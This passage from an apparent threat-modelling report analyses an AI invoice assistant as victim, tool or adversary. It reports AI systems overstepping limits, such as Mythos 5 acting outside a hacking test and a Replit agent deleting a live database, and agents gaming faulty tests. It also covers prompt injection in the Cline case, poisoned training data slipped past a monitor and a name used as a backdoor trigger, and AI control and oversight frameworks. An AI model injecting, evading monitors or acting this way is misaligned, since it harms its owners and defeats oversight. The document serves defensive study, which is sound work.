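In one set of tests, ρ averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. For two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 4.2 per cent within a family and 3.3 per cent across families, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. Replacing the second reviewer with a model from another family would remove less than a third of the extra risk. The measured benefit was even less dependable, because it changed with the method used to read the models' internal activity. With one method, both models accepted a false claim 9.8 per cent of the time within families and 8.9 per cent across them. A second method gave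 8.4 and 8.9 per cent, so pairs from different families did slightly worse.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found a larger benefit. He gave reviewers 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had produced the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent. However, the different model may have been a better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. Song also found that two sessions of the same model caught partly different errors, which is one reason to guess that a copy would miss half of the manipulated payments rather than all of them.

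Neither experiment involved an attacker. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test that did, with seven defences against jailbreaks on a single model. Every pair of defences that the researchers could measure tended to fail together, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Most of these associations disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the cause may have been that some attacks were harder for every defence to stop, rather than that the defences shared a flaw. Either way, if the company multiplies the separate miss rates in its tree, it will underestimate the chance that an attack gets past all the defences.

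The assumption that the reviewer misses every misaligned payment is a worst case, which no experiment here supports. But none of the agents METR studied after the Hugging Face break-in tried to alert a human, so it would be unwise to count on one copy reporting another.

### One model on both sides of the tree

The reviewing copy resembles the guard in the tree by Kordy and colleagues. The company can draw it as a defence and attach two attacks to it: "white text fools the reviewer" and "the reviewer shares the assistant's aim". The second has no real counterpart in the guard's tree, where somebody has to bribe, overpower or rob the guard. A misaligned reviewer could let a payment through without anyone's help.

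Attack–defense trees do not handle a component that may be an attacker well, because they assign each basic action to either the attacker or the defender. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues showed in *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* that, for the question of whether an attack can succeed, such a tree can be converted into a game in which one player wins exactly when the other loses. That game does not fit an assistant whose goal is to keep its invoice queue short, because rejecting a crooked supplier's invoice shortens the queue as much as paying it does.

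A team can represent this by drawing the model twice, once as the source of an attack and once as a defence. The diagram is then correct, but calculations based on it are wrong because they treat the two boxes as independent, although a single training fault could affect both. Kordy and colleagues considered letting several branches share a box, for example to show that two attacks involve the same window, but left that for later research because it would complicate the method.

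Conditional probabilities can solve this problem by letting the chance of one action depend on another. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer use them in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, where they call the assumption of independence "unrealistic for real-life situations". In their example, an antivirus program has a 90 per cent chance of running if someone has installed it and no chance if nobody has. In the second and third columns of the payment table, the reviewer's miss rate likewise depends on who or what is behind the payment.

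Few companies will build a full model of this kind for one assistant. A simpler precaution is to mark every box in the finished tree that relies on the same model, records or login as another box. Before multiplying the probabilities of two marked boxes, the team should estimate how often the second defence fails when the first has failed.

### Attackers who choose their moment

Even if the conditional probabilities are right, a fixed number describes a strategic attacker badly. Suppose the reviewer misses 5 per cent of wrongful payments on short invoices and 55 per cent of those on long ones, and that one invoice in ten is long. The average miss rate is 10 per cent, which is reasonable for errors that occur at random. But a supplier who has noticed the pattern will send a long invoice, for which the miss rate is 55 per cent. The assistant is better placed than any supplier to notice the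 pattern, because it sees which of its payments the reviewer sends back.

In 2008, the US National Research Council objected to a government model of bioterrorism risk that represented terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities supplied by experts, as one might for natural disasters. The council wanted the probability of an adversary's choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input", because terrorists watch what the defender does and adjust.

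Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which a ranking of attacks becomes wrong because the attacker knows it. Experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they seem unlikely to work. The attack in the middle therefore becomes the most likely.

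Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker strikes less often than a hasty one, but a larger share of its attacks succeed, so nobody can estimate the chance of success without knowing the threshold. An assistant that handles 300 invoices a month can be more patient than a supplier who may have only one to work with, because it can leave almost all of them untouched and wait for a good opportunity.

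In the third column of the payment table, only the misaligned assistant adapts to the fixed rule. Suppliers and clerks can learn the rule too, and the 4,800-euro payment to the cleaning firm was within it. If all three always stayed within the rule, it would stop none of them and the yearly total would rise to about 3.7 per cent.

Simple scoring schemes have a related problem. In *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), teams draw attack trees and then multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is. An attack that takes significant resources and has no public tools scores 1, and one that almost anyone could carry out with automated tools scores 5. In a trial on a chatbot that read customers' emails, hidden instructions scored 4 × 5 = 20, or "critical". Two repairs cut the success rate of the test attacks from 80 to 15 per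 cent, and the score fell to 10.

Ease is a reasonable stand-in for likelihood when many people would attack if they could, but not when the assistant is in the adversary role. A misaligned assistant needs no special tools or skills to submit a payment, so it would score 5 for ease, even though the company may have little reason to think its assistant is misaligned.

### Assuming the assistant is misaligned

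AI control is research on limiting the harm an AI system could do if it were misaligned. Researchers assume that the assistant is misaligned and work out how much harm it could still do, so they don't need the invented 1 per cent.

In the company's tree, this means setting the chance of a misaligned submission to 100 per cent. Under the assumptions of the third column, the payment then always goes through, so the useful quantity is the amount of money that could leave before anyone noticed, rather than a probability. The fixed rule limits each payment to 5,000 euros but doesn't limit the number of payments. If the assistant handles 70 invoices a week and the accounts department checks the bank statement every Friday, it could wrongly pay out 350,000 euros between checks, or more if it paid some invoices twice. The company might recover much of the money, since it would have gone to genuine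 suppliers. But the lack of a limit on the total is a serious gap that none of the three calculations revealed.

The drawback is that this method does not rank risks by likelihood. The company would get much the same 350,000 euros if it assumed that a supplier had complete control of the assistant, or that a clerk was giving it dishonest orders all week, because both would use the same payment system as a hostile assistant would. If it assumed that the bank's software was hostile, it would get a much larger figure. A company with a limited budget needs some idea of which of these is most likely.

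Brown and Cox suggest a compromise that suits this problem. The defender sets a range for the probability of misalignment, covering every value it considers possible, and picks the option whose worst expected result within that range is least bad. Assuming misalignment is the extreme case, in which the range includes 100 per cent.

Suppose the company believes only that the yearly chance of a misaligned submission is somewhere between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and it can afford one improvement. The first would halve the chance of manipulation. The second would catch nine in ten of the misaligned payments that now get through, and nothing else. With the other illustrative figures as in the third column, the yearly chance of a wrongful payment would be:

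| | If misaligned submissions are rare (0.1%) | If they are common (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.37% | 5.3% |
| Halve manipulation | 0.24% | 5.1% |
| Catch nine in ten misaligned payments | 0.28% | 0.77% |

Halving manipulation is slightly better if misaligned submissions are rare, but catching misaligned payments is far better if they are common. A company that wants to limit the worst case would choose the second improvement without knowing where in the range the true rate lies, though the choice still depends on the range itself. The two improvements are equally good when the chance of a misaligned submission is about 0.14 per cent a year, and below that, halving manipulation is better. Without a measured rate, the company cannot yet show whether its own rate is above or below that figure.

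## Which roles do the newer AI threat frameworks cover?

A STRIDE review or an attack tree can include a hostile assistant, but only if someone on the team thinks of it. Frameworks made for AI systems list threats, which should make the team less likely to miss one. Five of them are MAESTRO, ASTRIDE, STRIDE-AI, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications and MITRE ATLAS. All five cover threats to the assistant, and most cover some threats that people carry out through it. Only the OWASP list has an entry that clearly includes an assistant going wrong without an attacker.

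### Seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO, which divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers. A team assigns each part of its system to a layer and works through the threats that Huang lists there. It then looks for threats that cross layers, rates everything by likelihood and impact, plans defences, and repeats the work as the system changes. A team could divide the invoice assistant like this:

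| Layer | In the invoice assistant | One of Huang's threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI developer's model | A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Supplier records and the assistant's notes | Tampering with stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that connects the model to its tools | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The server | Theft of computing power |
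| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests and logs | False monitoring data that hides an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | The reviewing copy of the model | An attacker who takes control of a security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Staff, suppliers and any agents the suppliers use | An impostor posing as a legitimate agent |

The search across layers is the most useful step, because it covers multi-step attacks that reviewing each component separately can miss. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the server that runs an agent (layer 4) and puts malicious data in the agent's store (layer 2). That data then corrupts the next version of the model (layer 1).

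### Two ways to extend STRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (December 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". This category includes prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in what the agent reads or remembers), unsafe use of tools, and interference with the agent's reasoning. ASTRIDE is also a program that analyses a diagram of the system. Each of three AI models that can read images lists the threats it finds, and a fourth model merges the lists.

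In STRIDE-AI (May 2026), Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz instead give the original six categories new meanings. (An unrelated method from 2021, by Mauri and Damiani, has the same name.)

| STRIDE | STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a model and records users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants training data that makes the model misclassify |
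| Repudiation | Provenance loss | With logging off, nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated questions to a medical model reveal patients' data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Specially made inputs use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak gets the model to produce forbidden content |

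The team marks the trust boundaries on its diagram, looks for these six threats at each one and draws attack trees. It chooses repairs by risk score, which is the attack's ease multiplied by its impact, up to a maximum of 25. A score of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and 5 or less is low. An attack that is very hard to carry out but has the worst possible impact scores 5, so it counts as low risk even if a skilled, well-funded attacker could manage it.

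The new definitions also leave out some of the old meanings. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe elevation of privilege in AI as jailbreaking "rather than gaining root access" (full control of a computer), so an assistant that raises its own payment limit no longer has an obvious category. Yet their case study includes a threat of the older kind, in which a chatbot reads commands in a customer's email and gives the customer administrator rights. A company would do better to use STRIDE-AI alongside the original STRIDE than in place of it.

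### Ten risks and a catalogue of techniques

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (December 2025) is a checklist, which OWASP (2025) describes as a "starting point" for people who build or defend agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain the ten entries, each of which has a code:

- **ASI01, goal hijack:** hidden text redirects the agent, as in EchoLeak.
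- **ASI02, tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively. The example is the attack on Amazon Q.
- **ASI03, identity and privilege abuse:** leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope.
- **ASI04, supply chain vulnerabilities:** somebody poisons a component that the agent loads while it runs.
- **ASI05, unexpected code execution:** ordinary language becomes a route for running an attacker's code.
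- **ASI06, memory and context poisoning:** planted material changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards.
- **ASI07, insecure communication between agents:** forged messages misdirect a whole group.
- **ASI08, cascading failures:** a false signal passes through automated steps and does more harm at each one.
- **ASI09, exploitation of human trust:** a confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
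- **ASI10, rogue agents:** the agent itself shows misalignment, concealment or self-directed action.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is much larger. Version 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) groups attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, which are the aims those techniques are meant to achieve at some stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

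Many of the recent additions concern agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, lists techniques for poisoning an agent's tools or memory, and a kind of clickbait for agents that browse the web. Zenity, a security firm that worked with MITRE on the agent techniques, describes context poisoning as influencing the answers or actions of an agent's model by manipulating the context it uses. A planted note saying that the cleaning firm no longer needs purchase orders would be an example.

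Investigators use ATLAS to describe incidents in common terms. MITRE (2026) did this for the agent program OpenClaw and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. ATLAS doesn't come with a procedure for assessing a system, but *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) builds one on top of the catalogue. An assessor scores 62 security controls from 0 to 3 by inspecting files, settings and logs. Fixed rules then turn the scores into a rating of how feasible each ATLAS technique would be. If any core defence against a technique is missing, that technique gets the highest feasibility rating, however strong the other defences are.

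### Coverage by role

| Framework | Threats to the assistant | Threats through it | Threats from it, and their assumed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Yes. Attackers can change an agent's goals, poison its data or steal its model. | Partly. One entry covers jailbreaking, but none describes a rightful user who gives dishonest orders. | Partly. One agent's misaligned goals can spread to others, and the example of a cause is poisoned data. |
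| ASTRIDE | Yes. The added category includes prompt injection and context poisoning. | Only through the original STRIDE. Spoofing still covers an intruder with a stolen login. | No clear entry. Unsafe use of tools comes closest, but it is in a category of attacks. |
| STRIDE-AI | Yes. Tampering becomes the poisoning of a model or its training data. | Partly. Alignment bypass covers users who jailbreak a model. | No. None of the six example scenarios starts with the model's own aims. |
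| OWASP agentic list | Yes. Goal hijack covers hidden instructions like those in EchoLeak. | Partly. Tool misuse covers the Amazon Q attack, but no entry is named after a dishonest user. | Yes. Rogue agents covers misalignment, whether or not an outsider started it. |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes. Techniques include poisoning an agent's memory and tools. | Yes. Techniques include jailbreaking a model and deploying an AI agent. | Not in the tactics. All 16 describe what "the adversary" is doing, with AI systems as the target or the means. |

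The middle column has little on the dishonest clerk. That is understandable in lists of attacks on AI systems, because the clerk is attacking the company and the assistant works as designed. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* comes closer to covering the clerk, since one of its three attacker positions is an insider with authorised access to data. The other two are someone who can interfere with the system's suppliers and someone who can send the system requests, so there is no position for the model itself.

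### Misalignment that somebody else caused

Huang criticises older methods for neglecting goal misalignment, but in most of MAESTRO's examples an attacker causes the problem. In one, a share-trading agent maximises losses because it has been "corrupted". In another, misaligned goals spread between agents after somebody poisons the data. MAESTRO gives poisoning only as an example, so a team may add other causes. A few entries also fit agents acting without an attacker, such as "an agent or attacker" gaining unauthorised privileges, or trading agents colluding to manipulate prices.

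The examples influence where a team looks for problems. If the invoice company thinks of misalignment as the result of poisoning, it will search its supplier records and the assistant's notes for tampering. It could find none even if the assistant had learned in training to put a short queue ahead of accurate payments. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack also did not blame poisoning. OpenAI's own training had rewarded the models for cheating.

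One STRIDE-AI category has "alignment" in its name, which may mislead a team into thinking it covers misaligned models. In this category, alignment means the safety training that a user tries to get around. The category covers models that would behave well if users didn't do this, so it doesn't help with a model whose training went wrong.

ASTRIDE presents "unsafe tool invocation" as a set of attacks on agents, though the category could also describe the invoice assistant using a manager's password on its own initiative. Only some of the defences in the paper's sample output would help in that case. Access control on tools would restrain a misaligned assistant as well as a manipulated one, but cleaning the input would do nothing about misalignment.

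#### Rogue agents

According to two security companies' summaries, ASI10 does not require an attacker. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that prompt injection or a tampered component can start the problem, but that the entry concerns how the agent behaves afterwards. The entry includes agents that appear to comply while pursuing hidden objectives. Aikido describes rogue agents as "compromised or misaligned". Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate the entry with an incident at the software company Replit, whose coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, without any outsider telling it to.

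The entry is defined by behaviour, so a company can apply it by watching what an assistant does, without knowing why. But the entry also groups problems that need different remedies. Aikido's examples include an agent that keeps leaking data after a single prompt injection and a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. The company could stop the first by removing the planted text, while the second might need a different objective or model. The company's reviewing copy could fail like a third example, an approval agent that silently approves unsafe actions.

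OWASP also has a longer list of agent threats. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it has one entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) and another for rogue agents (T13), which partly separates the two ideas. A team that finds ASI10 too broad could use both entries.

#### ATLAS and the missing attacker

The newest ATLAS tactic, lateral movement, describes AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Those permissions would also make a misaligned agent dangerous, but the tactic is about an adversary moving towards the agent. AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* argues that ATLAS does not address an agent that is itself the source of the threat. Its publisher is promoting a rival catalogue, but ATLAS's tactics support the criticism. NIST's draft guide to attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is likewise arranged partly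 by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Some ATLAS tactics would still apply if the assistant were the adversary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected passwords and gained higher permissions, and ATLAS has a tactic for each. Initial access fits less well, because a company's own assistant is already inside its systems. Many ATLAS tactics follow MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) adapts ATT&CK to a hypothetical misaligned agent.

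### What testing the frameworks have had

ASTRIDE's evaluation mostly shows that its models learned from their training examples. The developers used about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with the threats already labelled, two-thirds for training and the rest split between validation and testing. The paper charts how the models' error fell during training. Error stayed higher on diagrams held back from training, which the developers acknowledge as a sign of overfitting, where a model partly memorises its examples.

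The paper then compares sample outputs. One model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools afterwards. That is an improvement, but the training data had taught the model to look for such threats. The paper gives no figure for how many threats the finished system finds, misses or wrongly reports, so only examples support its conclusion that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

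Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested STRIDE-AI on one chatbot, which ran on the small model Llama-3-8b in a sandbox. They wrote 50 hostile prompts of five kinds and ran each three times, and two reviewers judged the responses. Attacks that hid instructions in retrieved documents succeeded 75 per cent of the time before repairs and 10 per cent afterwards. These figures are at best rounded, because there were only 30 responses of each kind and 75 per cent of 30 isn't a whole number.

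The repairs clearly helped against these prompts, but the paper doesn't describe anyone rewriting the prompts to get past the repairs, as a determined supplier would. The drop in successful attacks also doesn't show that the STRIDE-AI categories were responsible, because a team could have thought of stripping hidden formatting from emails without them. The paper lists its reliance on a single case as a main limitation and adds that different analysts might give different risk scores.

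*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) evaluates MAESTRO using a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. The researchers tried two attacks: they replayed network traffic to overload the agent, and altered the log file it used as memory. Both attacks slowed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. They conclude that MAESTRO is workable in practice, which is reasonable for one prototype, but the experiment shows only that the two attacks work, not that MAESTRO finds threats other methods would miss. Both attacks came from outside, so neither tested how well MAESTRO handles misalignment.

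OWASP relied on expert review instead of an experiment. More than 100 people contributed to its list, and the review board included specialists from NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute. Their agreement is good evidence that practitioners consider these ten risks important, but it doesn't show that a team will find more of them by using the list.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues also point to real events and call the risks "the lived experience" of the first organisations to adopt agents. They name an incident for six of the ten entries, but two of these incidents sound more serious than they were. Microsoft found no customer affected by EchoLeak, and a syntax error stopped the Amazon Q attack.

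ATLAS handles this better by labelling the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. EchoLeak on its own would justify only the middle label. A company can use the labels to see which attacks have worked outside the laboratory, but not how often they happen, and the top level requires a threat actor.

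None of these tests included an assistant that was misaligned without outside help. In the comparison by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, all three methods missed excessive agency. Repeating that comparison with the OWASP agentic list and a system whose assistant is rewarded for closing invoices would be more informative, because it would show whether the list's entry for rogue agents helps a team notice one.

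## How does one role lead to another, and can they be told apart afterwards?

An incident can begin with an assistant in one role and end with the same assistant, or another, in a different role. Someone who tampers with training data may produce a model that misbehaves long afterwards with nobody directing it. A manipulated assistant can also let an attacker reach people who have never used it. By the time a company notices a wrongful payment, the original cause may be several steps earlier and in someone else's records.

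### From poisoned training data to a misaligned model

AI developers use automatic monitors to screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether harmful data could get past one. They told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its training data. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

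The method relies on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated areas. Training data can therefore make an invoice assistant dishonest without mentioning invoices.

The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by allowing practice on the developer's monitor. An outsider would rarely have that access, although a dishonest employee might. Screening is also only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment shows that a monitor can let harmful data through, but not how likely an attacker is to get such data into a commercial model.

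Training a model on suspicious data to test it may not expose the problem either. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can become harmful when mixed with clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to speak German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. A copy trained only on these lists never answered questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

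Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of writing numbers always occur together, so training cannot separate their effects and tends to link German with the task. The link doesn't show in ordinary conversation, which is a different task. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the best explanation for the trait. The name then becomes the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

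The same thing happened with misalignment. In the poisoned examples, an instruction told the assistant to care only about passing, and it gamed the criteria for its tasks. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of general questions under that instruction, about the same as an untrained copy. When clean examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate hardly changed under an ordinary instruction, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing unusual.

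The models were small, and most of their answers were still normal. But the results give a developer reason to test the whole training mixture as well as each dataset separately.

A poisoned model can be a victim or an adversary, depending on what happens later. If a supplier planted a trigger during training and later puts it in an invoice, the supplier is directing the harm and the assistant is a victim. If the poisoning made the model generally careless about its owner's wishes, it may pay the wrong invoices without anyone directing it. The assistant is then an adversary, even though a person caused the misalignment. The company would have no record of the tampering in either case, because it happened at the AI developer before the company installed the assistant.

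### From a manipulated assistant to an attack on others

Cline is a coding assistant that programmers install in their code editors. In December 2025, its developers set up a Claude agent to sort the bug reports on the GitHub page that hosts Cline's code. Security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, that its title went straight into the agent's prompt, and that the agent could run commands. When Khan tested an attack on his own copy of the project, a title telling the agent to install a package was enough to make it do so every time.

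The agent had no permission to publish new versions of Cline. But the package could run an attacker's code in the agent's environment, which shared a store of temporary files with the system that built Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could tamper with that store to steal the credentials for publishing the nightly versions. The same credentials also worked for the main releases.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. His three follow-ups got him only a ticket number, so he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent that day. By then, someone else had tried the attack. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found a bug report from late January whose title copied the method from Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible on GitHub.

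On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it over the next eight hours. Cline had tried to revoke the stolen credentials a week earlier, but told Khan that it had deleted the wrong one.

The damage was small. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw was not malicious and that the installation did not start its background service. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

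The attacker probably got in through the agent, but this is not certain. Khan called it the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. Bargury's discovery makes this more likely, but the attacker's code had disappeared from GitHub and Bargury could not recover all of it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still describes the exploit as having "reportedly" happened.

If this account is right, Cline's agent was a victim, and the attacker used it mainly to reach the publishing system. It did not choose the programmers or publish the altered version. If the attacker had then given orders to the newly installed OpenClaw agents, those agents would have been tools, used through stolen access.

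Hidden text in one invoice might similarly get the invoice assistant to email false payment instructions to every supplier. The emails would come from the company's real address, so the suppliers and their own assistants would have more reason to believe them than a stranger's message. The company's threat model should therefore list its suppliers' trust as an asset, as well as its own money.

### How cheating spreads between agents

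Assistants can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without an outside attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct answer would fail. The instructions were not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not finish the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

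When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Agents seem to copy an accepted cheat partly because they treat the acceptance as permission. Some mentioned the acceptance when explaining why they cheated. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. But the cheat also shows agents a method that works, which may be why rejecting it gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

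Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others, even though no label marked the cheat as accepted. On another problem, only the planted agent cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but in teams that started with an empty record, a third of the agents still cheated in the first round, largely because the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

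Vaid tested only programming, but the same thing could happen at the invoice company if several copies of its assistant share a payment history. Suppose hidden white text tricks one copy into paying an invoice without an order, and the history marks the payment as completed. Other copies may infer from this that orders are optional and start paying invoices that have no order and contain no hidden text. An investigator who looked only at a later payment would find no hidden text and no dishonest clerk, and could easily miss the supplier who started the problem.

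### When a misaligned assistant finds an accomplice

Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy its weights. The example rests on the fact that a system may need something only a person can provide. Anthropic reports that a real model, Mythos 5, ran into this kind of limit during a hacking test, when it needed an email account to upload a package to a public software library. It looked for a phone number to register an account and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, then found a free email service instead. It did not recruit anyone, but a person with a spare phone could have helped.

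In the accounts department, an assistant whose goal is a short queue might need a manager to approve an invoice from the cleaning firm that is over the assistant's approval limit. It could suggest the approval to a manager who already takes a share of the firm's income. Both would then be acting against the company, for different reasons. If the assistant instead deceived an honest manager with a false note, the manager would be the confused deputy.

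The approval record would look the same in both cases, and it would look no different if the dishonest manager had thought of the fraud alone. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the earlier conversation, which would show who first proposed the payment and what the manager knew.

### Investigating one wrongful payment

Suppose the company discovers the 4,800-euro payment for cleaning that nobody did, and does not know which role the assistant played. The investigator should first preserve everything the assistant read before it paid: the original invoice file, the notes and its tool results. The originals matter because a summary or printout could leave out white text. A clean invoice does not rule out manipulation, since a note from an older email could have had the same effect.

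The Cline attacker changed the title of the planted bug report to "user error" within minutes, and the report later disappeared from GitHub. Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, an independent public record of GitHub activity. An investigator who relied on the live page would have missed the best evidence of how the attack began.

Login and permission records can show whether a clerk ordered the payment, whether the clerk's session came from an unfamiliar computer, and whether the assistant used a password that nobody had given it. In the Cline case, StepSecurity noticed that the altered version came from a user account rather than the usual automatic system, and lacked the signed record that links a genuine release to its source code. This was strong evidence of an unauthorised release, but it could not show how the attacker had got the credential.

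#### Replaying the payment

To find out whose intent was behind the payment, the investigator can recreate the situation in a sandbox with no access to real money, using the same version of the model, and run it many times. Then the investigator changes one thing and runs it again:

| Change to the situation | If the assistant usually stops paying |
|---|---|
| Remove the white text | The text helped cause the payment, as an instruction or as a trigger learned in training |
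| Remove the clerk's order | The clerk's order helped cause it |
| Add the telephone cancellation to the records | The assistant probably made an honest mistake |
| Remove earlier payments made without orders | The assistant was probably following a bad example |

If the assistant keeps paying the invoice after all these changes, and even when the records clearly show that the company does not want it paid, misalignment becomes a much more likely explanation.

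One replay is not enough, because the model's output varies. Suppose the assistant pays in 40 of 50 runs with the white text and in 10 of 50 without it. If the text never discourages payment, about three-quarters of the payments made with it would not have happened without it, since (40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.75. That is good evidence that the supplier's trick mattered, but the assistant also paid 10 times without the text, which is a separate problem that filtering would not fix.

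The white text could also be a trigger for a backdoor rather than an instruction. Removing it would stop the payment in both cases, but reading it can help, because an instruction has to be readable as one, whereas a trigger can be as ordinary as the name Michael. The investigator can also give the same invoice to models from other developers. If several unrelated models follow the text, prompt injection is the simpler explanation. If only the company's model reacts, it may have a backdoor, or it may just be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

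Anthropic has used replays to investigate real incidents, mostly by adding evidence rather than removing an attacker's text. After a setup error gave Claude models internet access during hacking tests, Anthropic at first concluded that the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It later reran parts of the transcripts with different evidence about whether the systems were real and whether anyone had authorised the attacks.

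Two of the models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the test. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests better information would have helped, although attacking a real company without checking was still reckless.

Better information made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour. When the model was about to commit to uploading a malicious package, Anthropic added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still took steps outside the test in about 45 per cent of runs, much as before. It stopped trying to upload the package by that route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was on the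 public internet. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned.

Replays have weaknesses too. Anthropic had another model simulate the responses of outside systems, so the replays were not exact copies of the incident. The result also depends on where the replay starts. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more steps. Anthropic suspects that the model tends to continue what it was already doing. The invoice investigator should therefore start some replays before the assistant opens the invoice and others just before it pays.

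#### Records that the assistant cannot change

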